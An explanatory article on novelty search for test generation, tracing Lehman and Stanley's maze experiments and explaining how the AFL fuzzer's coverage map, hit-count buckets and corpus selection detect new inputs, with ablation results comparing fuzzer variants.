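# Novelty search for generating tests: from AFL-style fuzzing to machine-learning exploration of simulators

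## Novelty search and the problem of choosing tests

Novelty search is a method for exploring many possibilities by favouring candidates that differ from those already tried. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2008 as a way of evolving controllers for simulated robots. Engineers have since applied it to testing, where the candidates are program inputs or simulator settings and the aim is to find those that cause failures. AFL, a fuzzer that feeds altered inputs to programs to expose security bugs, contains a simple version in which each input either counts as new or does not. More elaborate versions search simulators for situations in which driving systems, robots and other learned systems fail.

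Testers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible tests, so they need a way to choose among them. A program that reads image files may receive any file, and the number of possible 1,000-byte files has more than 2,400 digits. Simulators present the same problem. Suppose ten settings (such as the speed of the car ahead, the rain and the height of the sun) describe one run on a simulated motorway, and each setting can take ten values. That makes ten billion possible runs, which would take one computer about 19,000 years at a minute each.

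A *system under test* is the program the tests are meant to break, such as the image reader or the software that steers the simulated car. An *oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a test passed or failed. A test might fail if the image reader crashes or the car hits something. A *scenario* is the full set of settings for one simulator run.

The simplest way to choose tests is *random search*, which draws them from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results. Researchers use it as the baseline for other methods. It is slow to find rare failures. If one scenario in a million ends in a collision, random search needs a million runs on average to find one, which takes nearly two years at a minute per run. However, the share of its tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails under that distribution, which a search directed towards failures does not provide.

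*Goal-guided search* uses the results of earlier tests, scoring each by how close it came to a failure and building new tests from the best scorers. For the car, the score might be the smallest gap between it and any other vehicle during the run. For the image reader, it might be how close the picture comes to filling the memory the program set aside for it. When the score improves steadily on the way to a failure, this can be much faster than choosing tests at random.

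The score can also lead the search away from a real fault. The search might find scenarios in which the car passes parked vehicles with thirty centimetres to spare. These score well, so the search refines them, narrowing the gap to twenty-nine centimetres and then twenty-eight, though the steering software handles every one safely. The real fault may appear only when a lorry hides a merging car, and the scenarios most like that one may all have gaps of several metres, so the search discards them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this kind of problem deceptive. Their everyday example is the finger trap, a tube that grips the fingers harder the more one pulls. To escape, one must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

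### The algorithm

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to drop the goal score and reward difference alone. In a testing setting, their algorithm becomes a loop:

1. Mutate. Make small random changes to some of the current candidates, such as a few bytes of a file or the speed of the car ahead.
2. Run the system under test on each new candidate. The oracle checks the outcome, and the tester keeps any failure for later study.
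3. Describe what the system did with a short list of numbers, the *behaviour descriptor*.
4. Score each candidate by how far its descriptor lies from those of earlier and current candidates. This is the *novelty score*.
5. Store the candidate permanently in the *archive* if its score exceeds a set threshold.
6. Select the highest scorers as parents and return to the first step.

The descriptor records behaviour, so two scenarios with quite different weather and traffic count as the same if the car did the same thing in both. The oracle's verdict does not affect the score, so a collision raises a test's score only if colliding was new behaviour for the car. Other searches combine novelty with a goal. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats this combination and pure novelty search as two distinct problems, and *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty*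 (2024), which generates tests for computer games, uses novelty only to break ties between candidates that did equally well on the goal.

The novelty score is a mean distance:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}\big(b(x),\,b(\mu_i)\big)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the descriptor of candidate $x$, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours, the tests in the archive and the current population whose descriptors are closest to $b(x)$. The tester chooses the distance measure to suit the system and finds a workable $k$ by experiment.

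Suppose that each run is described by one number, such as the hardest braking on a scale from 0 to 1, and that $k$ is 2. The archive holds behaviours 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, and this example ignores the current population. A candidate at 0.22 is 0.02 and 0.03 away from its nearest neighbours, 0.20 and 0.25, so its score is the average, 0.025. A candidate at 0.80 has the same two neighbours, at distances of 0.60 and 0.55, and scores 0.575. The search ranks the second candidate higher and, with a threshold of 0.1, archives only that one.

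Scores change as the archive grows. If a run at 0.79 joins the one at 0.80, a third candidate nearby, at 0.81, scores only 0.015, while one at 0.50, in the gap that no run has reached, scores 0.27. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, interpret the novelty score as a rough measure of density, with high values in the thinly populated parts of the behaviour space. They also point out that the score at a fixed point can change by any amount when new behaviours arrive, which makes it a poor signal for optimisers that adapt as they go. Their method uses a smoother density estimate instead, and it outperformed novelty search on several standard benchmarks. The original formula is still in use, for example in *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), which has the same mean distance and the same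 kind of archive threshold.

### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tried the method on a simulated robot in a maze. They kept the maze fixed and varied the robot's controller, a small neural network, whereas a tester would keep the controller fixed and vary its surroundings. In both cases, the difficulty is reaching a rare outcome, which is the goal for the robot and a bug for the tester.

The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that showed the direction of the goal, which it had to reach within a fixed time. Both mazes had dead ends that ran towards the goal but stopped short of it. In the harder maze, a successful route had to pass through places with much worse goal scores than the dead ends.

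The experiment compared three versions of the search. Goal-guided search scored a controller by how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its descriptor and measured difference by the squared distance between final positions. The third version assigned scores at random, which made the choice of parents random. All three used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Each had a population of 250 controllers and up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and only the reward differed. The table gives the runs in which a robot reached the goal, including those in a later variant of the hard maze.

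| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-guided search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, goal-guided search always succeeded, but it took an average of 56,334 evaluations, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. On the hard maze it succeeded three times (a later passage of the paper gives four), which either way was no better than picking parents at random. Lehman and Stanley's plots of final positions show that the robots clustered in dead ends under the goal score but spread through the maze under novelty search.

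A gap of 39 to 3 is too wide to be luck, but it supports only a limited conclusion about testing. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so their result shows that a sensible-looking score can be worthless. It doesn't show how often the scores testers use are that bad. The experiment also had no random-search baseline, in which each test is drawn afresh. Random selection still bred new controllers from old ones, so the population drifted step by step from its starting point. Lehman and Stanley caution against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general, though they also found an advantage on a standard walking task. Over 50 runs, two-legged simulated robots evolved for novelty covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved for distance.

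The bottom row of the table is the most useful one for a tester. With two walls removed, a robot could leave the maze and wander across open ground, where every new direction led to a new final position. Novelty search could easily keep finding new positions that had nothing to do with getting through the maze, and it went from succeeding in almost every run to succeeding in one in twenty.

### Even coverage of behaviour

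Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space, which would explain why final positions spread out across an enclosed maze. The feedback in the braking example suggests why. Crowded regions score low, so parents come from sparse regions. As their offspring fill those regions, the advantage moves elsewhere, and this continues until the coverage is even.

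Testers cannot sample behaviours evenly by direct means, because they choose inputs such as rain and traffic, and can only find out which scenario produces a hardest braking of 0.80 by running scenarios. Sampling the inputs evenly is easy, but it can leave behaviours sampled very unevenly. For example, if a system has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and a single behaviour equal to $x^{10}$, a random search that draws $x$ evenly will produce a behaviour below 0.1 in about 79% of its tests, because every $x$ up to 0.794 does so. Only about 1% of its tests will produce a behaviour above 0.9. A search that covered behaviour evenly would put a tenth of its tests in each of those bands.

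If the bug appears only in behaviours above 0.9, even coverage of behaviour hits it nearly ten times as often as random search does. If it appears only in behaviours below 0.01, random search does better, because 63% of random inputs land there, against 1% of evenly spread behaviours. Even coverage hits failures more often than random search only when they take up a larger share of the behaviour space than of the input space. Testers who use novelty search assume that they do.

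Experiments support the spreading itself. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) ran the hard maze again, along with a simulated arm that pushes a ball and a mathematical toy problem. To measure how much of the behaviour space a population could reach, they generated thousands of mutants from each candidate and counted the grid cells in which these landed. In the maze and the arm task, the mutants from novelty search reached more cells than those from goal-guided search or random selection, and spread over them more evenly. This held long after the search had reached the limits of the space. When they restarted the population and froze the set of earlier behaviours used for scoring, the spread stayed low. This is good evidence for the feedback explanation, because a frozen record cannot lower the scores in a newly crowded region.

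What counts as "even" depends on the distance measure, however. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, built a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Straight-line distance makes two points on neighbouring turns look close even when a long stretch of curve separates them. The mutations could also favour the outer turns. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when it measured distance along the curve and used mutations that favoured neither direction.

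A large archive corrected the problem without either repair, because it drove the search back towards the centre as the outer turns filled up. It needed more than 1,000 stored behaviours to do this reliably, which is a lot for a single curve. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, an archive capped at 250 entries was enough for all 40 runs to succeed, so the archive size a tester needs depends heavily on the problem.

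The theory also describes long-run behavior, which a search in an unbounded space may never reach. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, ran a simplified novelty search on points with five unbounded coordinates, measuring distance between the points themselves. Coverage improved at first and then stalled. The archive kept growing, but the new points fell inside the region it already spanned.

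### Where newness finds bugs

Novelty search can help testing because random inputs often repeat the same behaviour. An image reader, for example, rejects most random files, and after the first few hundred rejections the tester learns very little from another. A search that gives repeated behaviour a lower score can use its runs to look for something new. Ordinary use and testing also exercise the common behaviours repeatedly, so the remaining bugs are more likely to be in behaviour that few inputs trigger.

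Novelty search also preserves intermediate steps. A file with a valid header may be no nearer to crashing the program than a file of random bytes, yet it gets further into the code, and a mutant of it may get further still. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones. Novelty search keeps them because they are different, whereas a goal score would have to be designed in advance to reward them.

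All this assumes that the descriptor captures the differences that matter. Doncieux and colleagues point out that a maze robot's final orientation, unlike its final position, gives no information about its ability to navigate, because a robot can reach every orientation by spinning on the spot. A tester who describes a drive only by how it ended has the same problem. A run with a near miss and a run without one can end in the same lane at the same speed, and the search will discard the near miss as a repeat.

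A bad descriptor can make novelty search worse than random sampling. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared the two methods for finding distinct group behaviours in robot swarms. With features that people had designed for swarms, novelty search found between 18% and 32% more behaviours, depending on how the researchers grouped the results. With features from ResNet18, an image-recognition network not trained on swarms, random sampling did better every time. Novelty search still found novelty, but in features that were not meaningful for swarm behaviour.

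Adding detail to the descriptor is the obvious safeguard, but the evidence on it conflicts. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, warn that too much detail enlarges the behaviour space and draws the search into regions irrelevant to the task. Lehman and Stanley saw no such harm when they described each maze run by 200 positions along the way (400 numbers), and novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to NEAT, which begins with small networks and therefore tries simple behaviours before chaotic ones. Mutating files or traffic scenarios has no such order, so searches that rely on it may not tolerate extra detail as well.

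Coarse descriptors worked surprisingly well in the same maze, as long as they grouped only behaviours that were really alike. When Lehman and Stanley divided the floor into 16 squares and recorded only the square in which the robot finished, the search still found the goal, though it needed about three times as many evaluations (117,107 on average). When they used distance from the goal as the descriptor, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Places on opposite sides of the maze can be the same distance from the goal, so a new stepping stone can look identical to a dead end already in the archive.

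Some behaviour spaces are too large to fill. If a tester divides each number in a descriptor into ten bands, 10,000 runs could at best visit every cell of a four-number space. With six numbers, the same budget reaches at most 1% of the cells, and with eight, one cell in ten thousand. Covering a space that large evenly would take far more runs than the tester can make, and the search will probably miss a bug confined to a few cells.

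The opposite condition, in which a wide range of inputs all produce one behaviour, also causes trouble. *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors* (2022), on a related method for exploring physical systems, notes that mutation within such a range can amount to diffusion, and that the problem grows with the number of input settings. For example, if an image reader returns the same error message for every malformed file, all those files have the same descriptor and therefore the same novelty score. Novelty scores then can't guide the search until a mutant happens to pass the reader's check.

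## How AFL recognises a new input

Two malformed files that produce the same error message may have caused the image reader to run different code. One may have failed at the first byte and the other at a checksum near the end. A tester can tell them apart by recording which code ran. AFL does this for every input it tries and uses the record to decide whether the input is new.

Fuzzing began without any such record. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word *fuzz* to a 1990 program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. This is *black-box* fuzzing, in which the fuzzer has access only to the program's inputs and outputs. *White-box* fuzzers analyse the program's logic to work out which inputs would reach a given piece of code, which is systematic but slow. AFL, a *grey-box* fuzzer, collects a little information about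 each run and is still fast enough to make hundreds of runs a second.

A toy program in the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, another grey-box fuzzer, shows why a little information helps. The program crashes if its input begins with "HI!", and it checks the three characters one at a time. Three random bytes have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching. A black-box fuzzer that produces an H gains nothing, because the program still doesn't crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects that the H made new code run, so it keeps that input and mutates it, and can find the characters one by one. In the documented run, libFuzzer found new coverage at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 and then crashed the program, though it was also helped by a feature that reads the values a program compares.

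### The loop

Michał Zalewski released AFL, short for American Fuzzy Lop, in 2013. AFL's documentation describes a simple loop. With the reading of the coverage map spelled out, it has six steps:

1. Take the next input from the queue, the ordered list that holds AFL's corpus. The user supplies the first few.
2. Trim it. AFL deletes blocks of the file in turn and makes a deletion permanent if the program's coverage stays exactly the same.
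3. Mutate the trimmed input.
4. Run the program on the mutant. If the program crashes or hangs, the mutant is a candidate for a separate folder of failures.
5. Read the coverage map, a table of the jumps the program made between blocks of code.
6. Add the mutant to the end of the queue if the map shows something new, and otherwise discard it. Repeat from step 3 until the input has had its share of mutants, then return to step 1.

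Trimming helps because the program runs faster on short files, and a random change to a short file is more likely to hit a byte that matters. It typically removes 5–20% of a file, according to *Technical Details*, Zalewski's whitepaper on AFL. The developers of AFL++, AFL's successor, publish a copy of the whitepaper with a warning that it is outdated.

AFL first mutates an input systematically. It flips each bit in turn, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as zero and the largest possible integer. The next stage, called havoc, applies between 2 and 128 random changes together. If a full pass through the queue finds nothing new, AFL also splices pairs of inputs together. Apart from a few shortcuts, such as skipping bytes that had no effect on coverage, AFL chooses mutations without guidance and directs the search by deciding which of the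 resulting inputs to keep.

AFL keeps very few of the inputs it runs. A sample status screen in its user guide shows 27.4 million runs in eight and a half hours and a queue of 2,095 inputs, or about one for every 13,000 runs. AFL's havoc stage produced 1,903 of the finds.

AFL also rejects some inputs that reach new code because they run too slowly. By default, it stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as the program took in an initial calibration. Zalewski reasoned that an input that adds 1% to the coverage but runs a hundred times slower is not worth the extra time, and that a faster mutant may reach the same code later.

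### The coverage map

To record coverage, AFL adds a few instructions to the program at compile time and gives each block of code a random number. On a jump from block $A$ to block $B$, which is an edge, the added instructions compute

$$\text{entry}(A \to B) = B \oplus \lfloor A/2 \rfloor$$

Here $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The instructions then add 1 to the byte at that position in a table of 65,536 bytes, or 64 KB.

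Halving $A$ makes the entry depend on the direction of the jump. If $A$ is 12 (1100 in binary) and $B$ is 10 (1010), the jump from $A$ to $B$ goes to entry 12 and the jump back goes to entry 9. Without the halving, both would go to entry 6, and every jump from a block to itself would go to entry 0.

Recording jumps between blocks instead of the blocks themselves partly captures the order of execution. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks but share only one jump, A→B. Zalewski chose to record jumps because security bugs more often come from an unexpected jump than from reaching a new block.

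After the run, AFL uses the table as its behaviour descriptor. The table is large enough for the few thousand branches of a typical target, but small enough to fit in the processor's cache and for AFL to read in microseconds.

### Eight buckets and one comparison

Exact counts would make too many runs look new. A loop that handles one byte at a time runs 47 times on one file and 48 times on a file one byte longer, but the difference rarely matters. AFL therefore sorts the counts into eight buckets and gives each bucket one bit of a byte.

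| Times the edge ran | Bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 |
| 2 | 00000010 |
| 3 | 00000100 |
| 4–7 | 00001000 |
| 8–15 | 00010000 |
| 16–31 | 00100000 |
| 32–127 | 01000000 |
| 128 and above | 10000000 |

The top bucket misses an edge that runs exactly 256 times, because the one-byte counter returns to zero after 255 and the edge looks as if it never ran. Zalewski accepted this because it happens rarely and preventing it would slow the program down.

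AFL keeps a second table of the same size to record what it has not yet seen, with every bit initially set to 1. After each run, it combines the two tables with a bitwise AND, which leaves a 1 only where both have a 1. Each remaining 1 marks an edge that has reached a bucket for the first time. If any remain, AFL keeps the input and changes those bits to 0 in the second table. An edge that has never run still has all eight of its bits set to 1, so the same comparison detects both new edges and new buckets for known edges.

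Suppose that three mutants differ only in how often they run one loop edge, which no earlier input has run.

| Loop runs | Bit for this run | Unseen before | Result | Unseen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00001000 | 11111111 | Keep | 11110111 |
| 6 | 00001000 | 11110111 | Discard | 11110111 |
| 9 | 00010000 | 11110111 | Keep | 11100111 |

The order matters. If the mutant with six repetitions had come first, AFL would have kept it and discarded the one with five.

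The comparison is fast because processors can apply AND to many bits at once. The copy of AFL in Chromium's source code compares eight entries at a time, so it covers the whole table in 8,192 steps, and most steps end immediately because the program ran none of the eight edges. The comparison takes the same amount of work however many inputs the corpus holds.

The table also limits the size of the corpus. It starts with 524,288 ones, and each mutant that AFL keeps turns at least one of them into a zero, so AFL can add at most that many inputs. In practice the corpus usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. About 10–30% of those reached a new edge, and AFL kept the rest because they produced a new count on an edge it had already seen.

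AFL checks each entry separately and ignores combinations. If the corpus holds a colour picture without a comment and a grey one with a comment, a colour picture with a comment may not run any edge a new number of times, in which case AFL will discard it. This is deliberate, because a fuzzer that kept an input for every route would soon have too many. A program with twenty independent yes-or-no choices has more than a million routes through it but only forty edges leading out of those choices. The whitepaper's example of a discarded route is a little misleading, because AFL would keep it. The route goes three times round a loop of previously covered edges, so it contains no new edge, but its counts would fall into new buckets.

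AFL applies a similar test to crashes, using a separate table that ignores hit counts. It treats a crash as unique if its run includes an edge that no earlier crash included, or lacks an edge that every earlier crash had. This keeps AFL from saving many mutants that trigger the same bug in much the same way.

### Edges that share an entry

Because the block numbers are random, two edges can share an entry. Suppose an edge in the routine for reading colours and an edge in the routine for reading comments share entry 500, and an earlier input took the first edge once. A mutant that takes only the second edge, once, also puts a count of 1 in entry 500. AFL detects nothing new there and may discard the mutant, even though it is the first input to reach the comment routine.

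If the mutant runs both routines once, the count is 2. If that count falls in a new bucket, AFL keeps the mutant, although the count looks like one edge running twice. The whitepaper describes this protection from the counters as "accidental". It works only when the same input runs both edges or when the count falls in a bucket AFL has not seen before.

Such collisions become more common as programs grow. AFL++'s copy of the whitepaper lists collision rates of 0.75% of edges for a program with 1,000 branches, 7% for 10,000 and 30% for 50,000. These percentages match the share of edges that would land on an already occupied entry if AFL placed edges at random. If the edges already in those entries are also counted, about 14% of all edges in a program with 10,000 branches share an entry with another.

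A larger table would have fewer collisions, but AFL would take longer to read it after every run. Debian's *MapDensity.md*, a page of AFL++ documentation, describes this trade-off, in which a slower fuzzer misses edges because it tests fewer inputs. For programs that fill more than 70% of the table, AFL's user guide suggests recording only a fraction of the branches instead.

Numbering the edges in sequence eliminates collisions. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, made this change to AFL with a simple counter, and AFL++ has offered a version of it since release 2.66c that also fits the table to the size of the program. However, this numbering can't track jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs.

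### Choosing what to mutate next

A corpus of several thousand inputs contains a lot of repetition, because a later input often runs all the code its ancestor ran and more. AFL therefore marks a smaller set as *favoured* and spends most of its time on those inputs. For each entry in the map, it records the input with the smallest product of running time and file length among those that reached it. It then goes through the entries in order. If no favoured input covers an entry yet, AFL favours the input recorded for it and marks everything else that input reaches as covered.

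For example, suppose input P runs edges 1, 2 and 3 with a score of 200, Q runs edges 2 and 3 with a score of 100, and R runs edges 3 and 4 with a score of 50, where lower scores are better. P is the only input that runs edge 1, so AFL favours it and marks edges 1 to 3 as covered. AFL then favours R to cover edge 4. It does not favour Q, even though Q has the lowest score of the inputs that run edge 2. If AFL had started from edge 4 and worked backwards, it would have favoured all three inputs, so the method finds a small set but not always the smallest.

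The favoured inputs cover every edge in the map but not every bucket, because AFL ignores the counts when it chooses them. AFL may have added the mutant that ran the loop nine times to the corpus for that reason alone, but it won't necessarily favour it. The favoured set is usually five to ten times smaller than the corpus, though on the sample status screen it was 879 of the 2,095 inputs.

AFL never deletes the inputs it does not favour, but it usually skips them. When a favoured input is still waiting for its first turn, AFL skips 99% of them. Otherwise it skips 95% of those that have already had a turn and 75% of those that have not. Zalewski chose these percentages by trial and error. *Implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (Zalewski, 2014), an early description of the program, gives a single figure of 90% in place of the 95% and 75%.

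AFL uses another score to set how many random mutants it makes from each chosen input. Fioraldi and colleagues explain that AFL multiplies this score by 0.1 to 3 depending on the input's speed, and by 0.25 to 3 depending on how many map entries the input fills. It also raises the score for recent discoveries and for inputs at the end of a long line of mutants, which blind fuzzing would have been unlikely to produce.

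### How this differs from Lehman and Stanley's algorithm

Fioraldi and colleagues call AFL's rule for keeping inputs novelty search and consider it one of AFL's major, often forgotten contributions. Zalewski didn't present it that way. In the whitepaper, he described AFL as "a collection of hacks" that worked in practice and disclaimed any particular theory. AFL nevertheless follows the same basic loop as Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, though it carries out most of the steps differently.

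AFL's test only determines whether an input is new, whereas Lehman and Stanley's score measures how new it is. AFL adds a mutant to the queue whether it runs one loop nine times instead of five or reaches an entire unexplored part of the program. The code records whether the mutant produced a new edge or only a new count, but AFL keeps it either way. Like Lehman and Stanley's archive threshold, the buckets determine how large a difference must be to count.

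Novelty search compares each candidate with individual earlier behaviours, which it has to store and search, whereas AFL merges everything it has seen into one table. With 10,000 stored descriptors of 64 KB each, a straightforward search for nearest neighbours would read about 650 MB after every run, while AFL reads only its two small tables. However, AFL can't recognise a new combination of behaviours it has already seen, because the merged table doesn't show which ones occurred together.

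Lehman and Stanley's version uses the archive only for comparison and picks parents from the current population. A useful stepping stone can therefore drop out of the population and have no more offspring, even if its behaviour stays in the archive. AFL's corpus is both archive and breeding population. An input from the first hour can become a parent again on the third day, so AFL never loses a stepping stone once it has kept one. The exception is crashing inputs, which AFL normally sets aside instead of breeding from them.

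AFL differs most from novelty search in how it chooses parents. Lehman and Stanley's search prefers parents with the highest novelty scores, which pushes it towards even coverage of behaviour. AFL chooses mainly by speed, size and coverage, with only a modest bonus for recent finds, and it keeps an input in the corpus however many similar ones arrive later. The favoured set pushes less strongly towards even coverage, because every edge must have at least one favoured input that runs it, no matter how many inputs in the corpus reach that edge. But AFL's original rules don't measure how crowded an input's surroundings are, so the argument that novelty search tends towards even coverage doesn't apply to AFL.

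### What later fuzzers have kept

AFL++ keeps the comparison almost unchanged. On processors that allow it, the copy of AFL++ in Android's source code first scans the table 32 or 64 bytes at a time, and runs the full check only if the scan finds something. Most of AFL++'s changes are to the code around the check. Its *Changelog* lists support for up to 4 billion edges, new methods for choosing inputs from the queue, and splicing being turned off by default because research had shown it was counterproductive. AFL++ turns splicing back on after two passes through the queue without a find.

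libFuzzer uses the same eight buckets, and a comment in LLVM's *FuzzerTracePC.h* credits them to AFL. It treats each pairing of a counter and a bucket as a separate feature and keeps an input that shows a new one. It can also replace an input with a smaller one that has the same features, so unlike AFL's corpus, its corpus can lose members. Its schedule for choosing parents has settings for the rarest features, which brings it closer to Lehman and Stanley's preference for sparse regions. libFuzzer's original developers have since moved to another fuzzer, Centipede, and LLVM now promises only fixes for important bugs.

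LibAFL, a library of components for building fuzzers, offers AFL's test as one of several options, and its documentation uses the term novelty search. Another option accepts an input only if it raises some entry above that entry's previous maximum. In the loop example, both tests would keep the mutants with five and nine repetitions and discard the one with six. If a fourth mutant then ran the loop twice, AFL's test would keep it because the bucket for two repetitions is still unseen, but the maximum test would discard it.

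## What AFL's novelty rule adds and what it discards

AFL's rule for keeping inputs works alongside many other features, so AFL's record of finding bugs doesn't show how much the rule contributes. To find out, Fioraldi and colleagues changed one feature of AFL at a time and compared each altered version with the original. They used FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, and 25 programs with known bugs. They ran each version on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time.

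For each program, FuzzBench takes the median number of bugs each version finds over the 20 runs and scores it as a percentage of the best version's median. If the best version's median is four bugs and AFL's is three, AFL scores 75. A version's final score is its average over all the programs. This score depends on which other versions take part, so the unmodified AFL scored from 74 to 95 in the nine experiments, and only scores from the same experiment are comparable.

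### Novelty against a coverage score

Some fuzzers keep an input only if it maximises a score, usually called a fitness function. Fioraldi and colleagues built a version of AFL that does this, with a formula simplified from an earlier fuzzer, VUzzer:

$$f(i) = |B(i)| \sum_{b \in B(i)} \log_2 \text{freq}(b)$$

Here $B(i)$ is the set of code blocks that input $i$ runs, $|B(i)|$ is the number of those blocks, and $\text{freq}(b)$ is how many times block $b$ runs. For files longer than 50,000 bytes, the formula also divides by the logarithm of the length to stop the search from favouring ever larger files.

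Suppose an input runs ten blocks four times each. Each block contributes $\log_2 4 = 2$, so the sum is 20 and the score is 200. One mutant runs the same ten blocks eight times each and scores 300. A second mutant skips the loops and runs twelve blocks once each, two of them new. It scores 0, because $\log_2 1 = 0$. A search that maximises the score keeps the first mutant and discards the second, although only the second reaches new code. AFL would keep both, the first for its new counts and the second for its new edges.

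| Rule for keeping inputs | Bug score |
|---|---|
| Novelty (unmodified AFL) | 83.32 |
| Novelty and fitness | 83.08 |
| Fitness alone | 70.17 |

Adding the fitness function to the novelty rule made almost no difference. The combined version did better on libhtp, which parses web traffic, and AFL did better on poppler, which reads PDF files. Fitness alone was clearly worse on average, but it was the best version on four of the 25 programs. All four results were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

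One of the four was the PHP interpreter, where only the version using fitness alone found any bugs, and it did so without reaching any code beyond what its starting inputs covered. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were in the code those inputs covered, behind conditions that take many attempts to satisfy. The fitness version stayed there and behaved like a black-box fuzzer. AFL spent its time on the new code it kept finding elsewhere, much as Lehman and Stanley's robots wandered across open ground once two walls of the maze were gone.

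The experiment shows that AFL's rule beats one simple way of maximising coverage. It doesn't compare novelty with the kind of goal score a tester might use for a simulated car, because VUzzer's formula rewards running a lot of code without measuring how close the program came to crashing. The experiment also doesn't include random search for comparison.

### Finer newness can find fewer bugs

Fioraldi and colleagues also switched off AFL's hit counts, so that it recorded only whether each edge ran, not how often. The bug score rose from 74.36 to 88.09, although they had expected the change to give worse results.

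The results for individual programs are more mixed than the averages. AFL with hit counts found more bugs on six programs (two of the differences were statistically significant), and AFL without them found more on five (four significant). The medians were equal on the other 14. The average changed so much because dropping the counts made a large difference on a few programs, including PHP and grok, an image decompressor.

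On grok, the version without hit counts also covered more code. Most inputs in a typical AFL corpus are there only because they produced new hit counts, and many of them resemble one another. The likely cause is that AFL spends time mutating these inputs instead of ones at the edge of unexplored code.

On a separate set of 22 programs that FuzzBench uses to measure coverage, AFL instead did better with hit counts, scoring 99.63 compared with 97.99 without them. Hit counts help when a program reaches its next piece of code only after a loop has run a certain number of times. Since neither setting is best for every program, Fioraldi and colleagues advise testers who run several fuzzers in parallel to switch hit counts off in at least one of them.

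The remaining experiments changed what AFL does with inputs after it has kept them.

| Change to AFL | Score before | Score after | Programs significantly better after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutate the newest inputs first | 82.94 | 90.33 | 2 |
| Remove the bonus for recent finds | 90.51 | 87.63 | – |
| Make a random number of mutants per input | 90.51 | 93.52 | 1 |
| Ignore speed and size when choosing favoured inputs | 87.00 | 90.14 | 2 |
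| Choose no favoured inputs | 87.00 | 81.94 | 2 |
| Don't trim inputs | 88.81 | 99.25 | 5 |
| Splice inputs during the havoc stage | 94.66 | 97.15 | 2 |
| Double the time limit | 94.70 | 97.43 | 0 |
| Give every edge its own map entry | 89.44 | 96.52 | 2 |

The first two rows suggest that AFL would gain from favouring novelty more strongly. It did better when it started with its latest discoveries and worse when it gave them no extra mutants. But the evidence is thin, because at the usual 5% threshold, 25 comparisons between equally good fuzzers would produce about one significant result by chance. A table row with only one or two significant results therefore means little. Fioraldi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their differences were not significant, even with 20 repetitions. They registered the study in advance, which limits selective reporting, although they already had preliminary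 findings on hit counts and fitness by then.

The trimming result is the strongest in the table. Trimming leaves the coverage unchanged, but the deleted bytes may have put the program into a state that coverage doesn't record. Trimming also wastes time on complex formats such as PDF, where almost any deletion changes the coverage and AFL has to restore the deleted bytes. The five programs that did significantly better without trimming all read structured files.

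AFL's preference for small, fast inputs has a similar drawback. On mruby, a Ruby interpreter, AFL found more bugs and eventually covered more code when it ignored speed and size. Slower inputs had apparently brought the interpreter into states from which a further mutation could reach new code.

### Coverage guidance against black-box fuzzing

Random inputs are a strong baseline. In the 1990 study that began fuzzing, they crashed or hung about a third of the Unix programs tested, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). Coverage guidance has to find enough additional bugs to justify the time it spends recording coverage.

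Zalewski compared the two on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a text file. The fuzzers differed only in which inputs they kept, and their results are in AFL++'s copy of the whitepaper. One experiment started with a dummy text file and the other with a valid list of edits.

| Inputs kept | Edges reached from a dummy file | Edges reached from a valid file |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file, before fuzzing | 163 | 717 |
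| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 | 1,409 |
| Those that run a new block | 1,130 | 1,649 |
| Those that run a new edge | 2,070 | 1,734 |
| Those that run a new edge or a new count (AFL) | 2,597 | 2,040 |

Starting from the dummy file, blind fuzzing added 102 edges and AFL added 2,434, about 24 times as many. Starting from the valid file, blind fuzzing added 692 and AFL added 1,323, less than twice as many. The starting file probably explains much of the drop in AFL's advantage, because a valid file already contains structure that AFL would otherwise have to build up one discovery at a time. It may not explain all of the drop, because the second experiment also left out AFL's random mutations.

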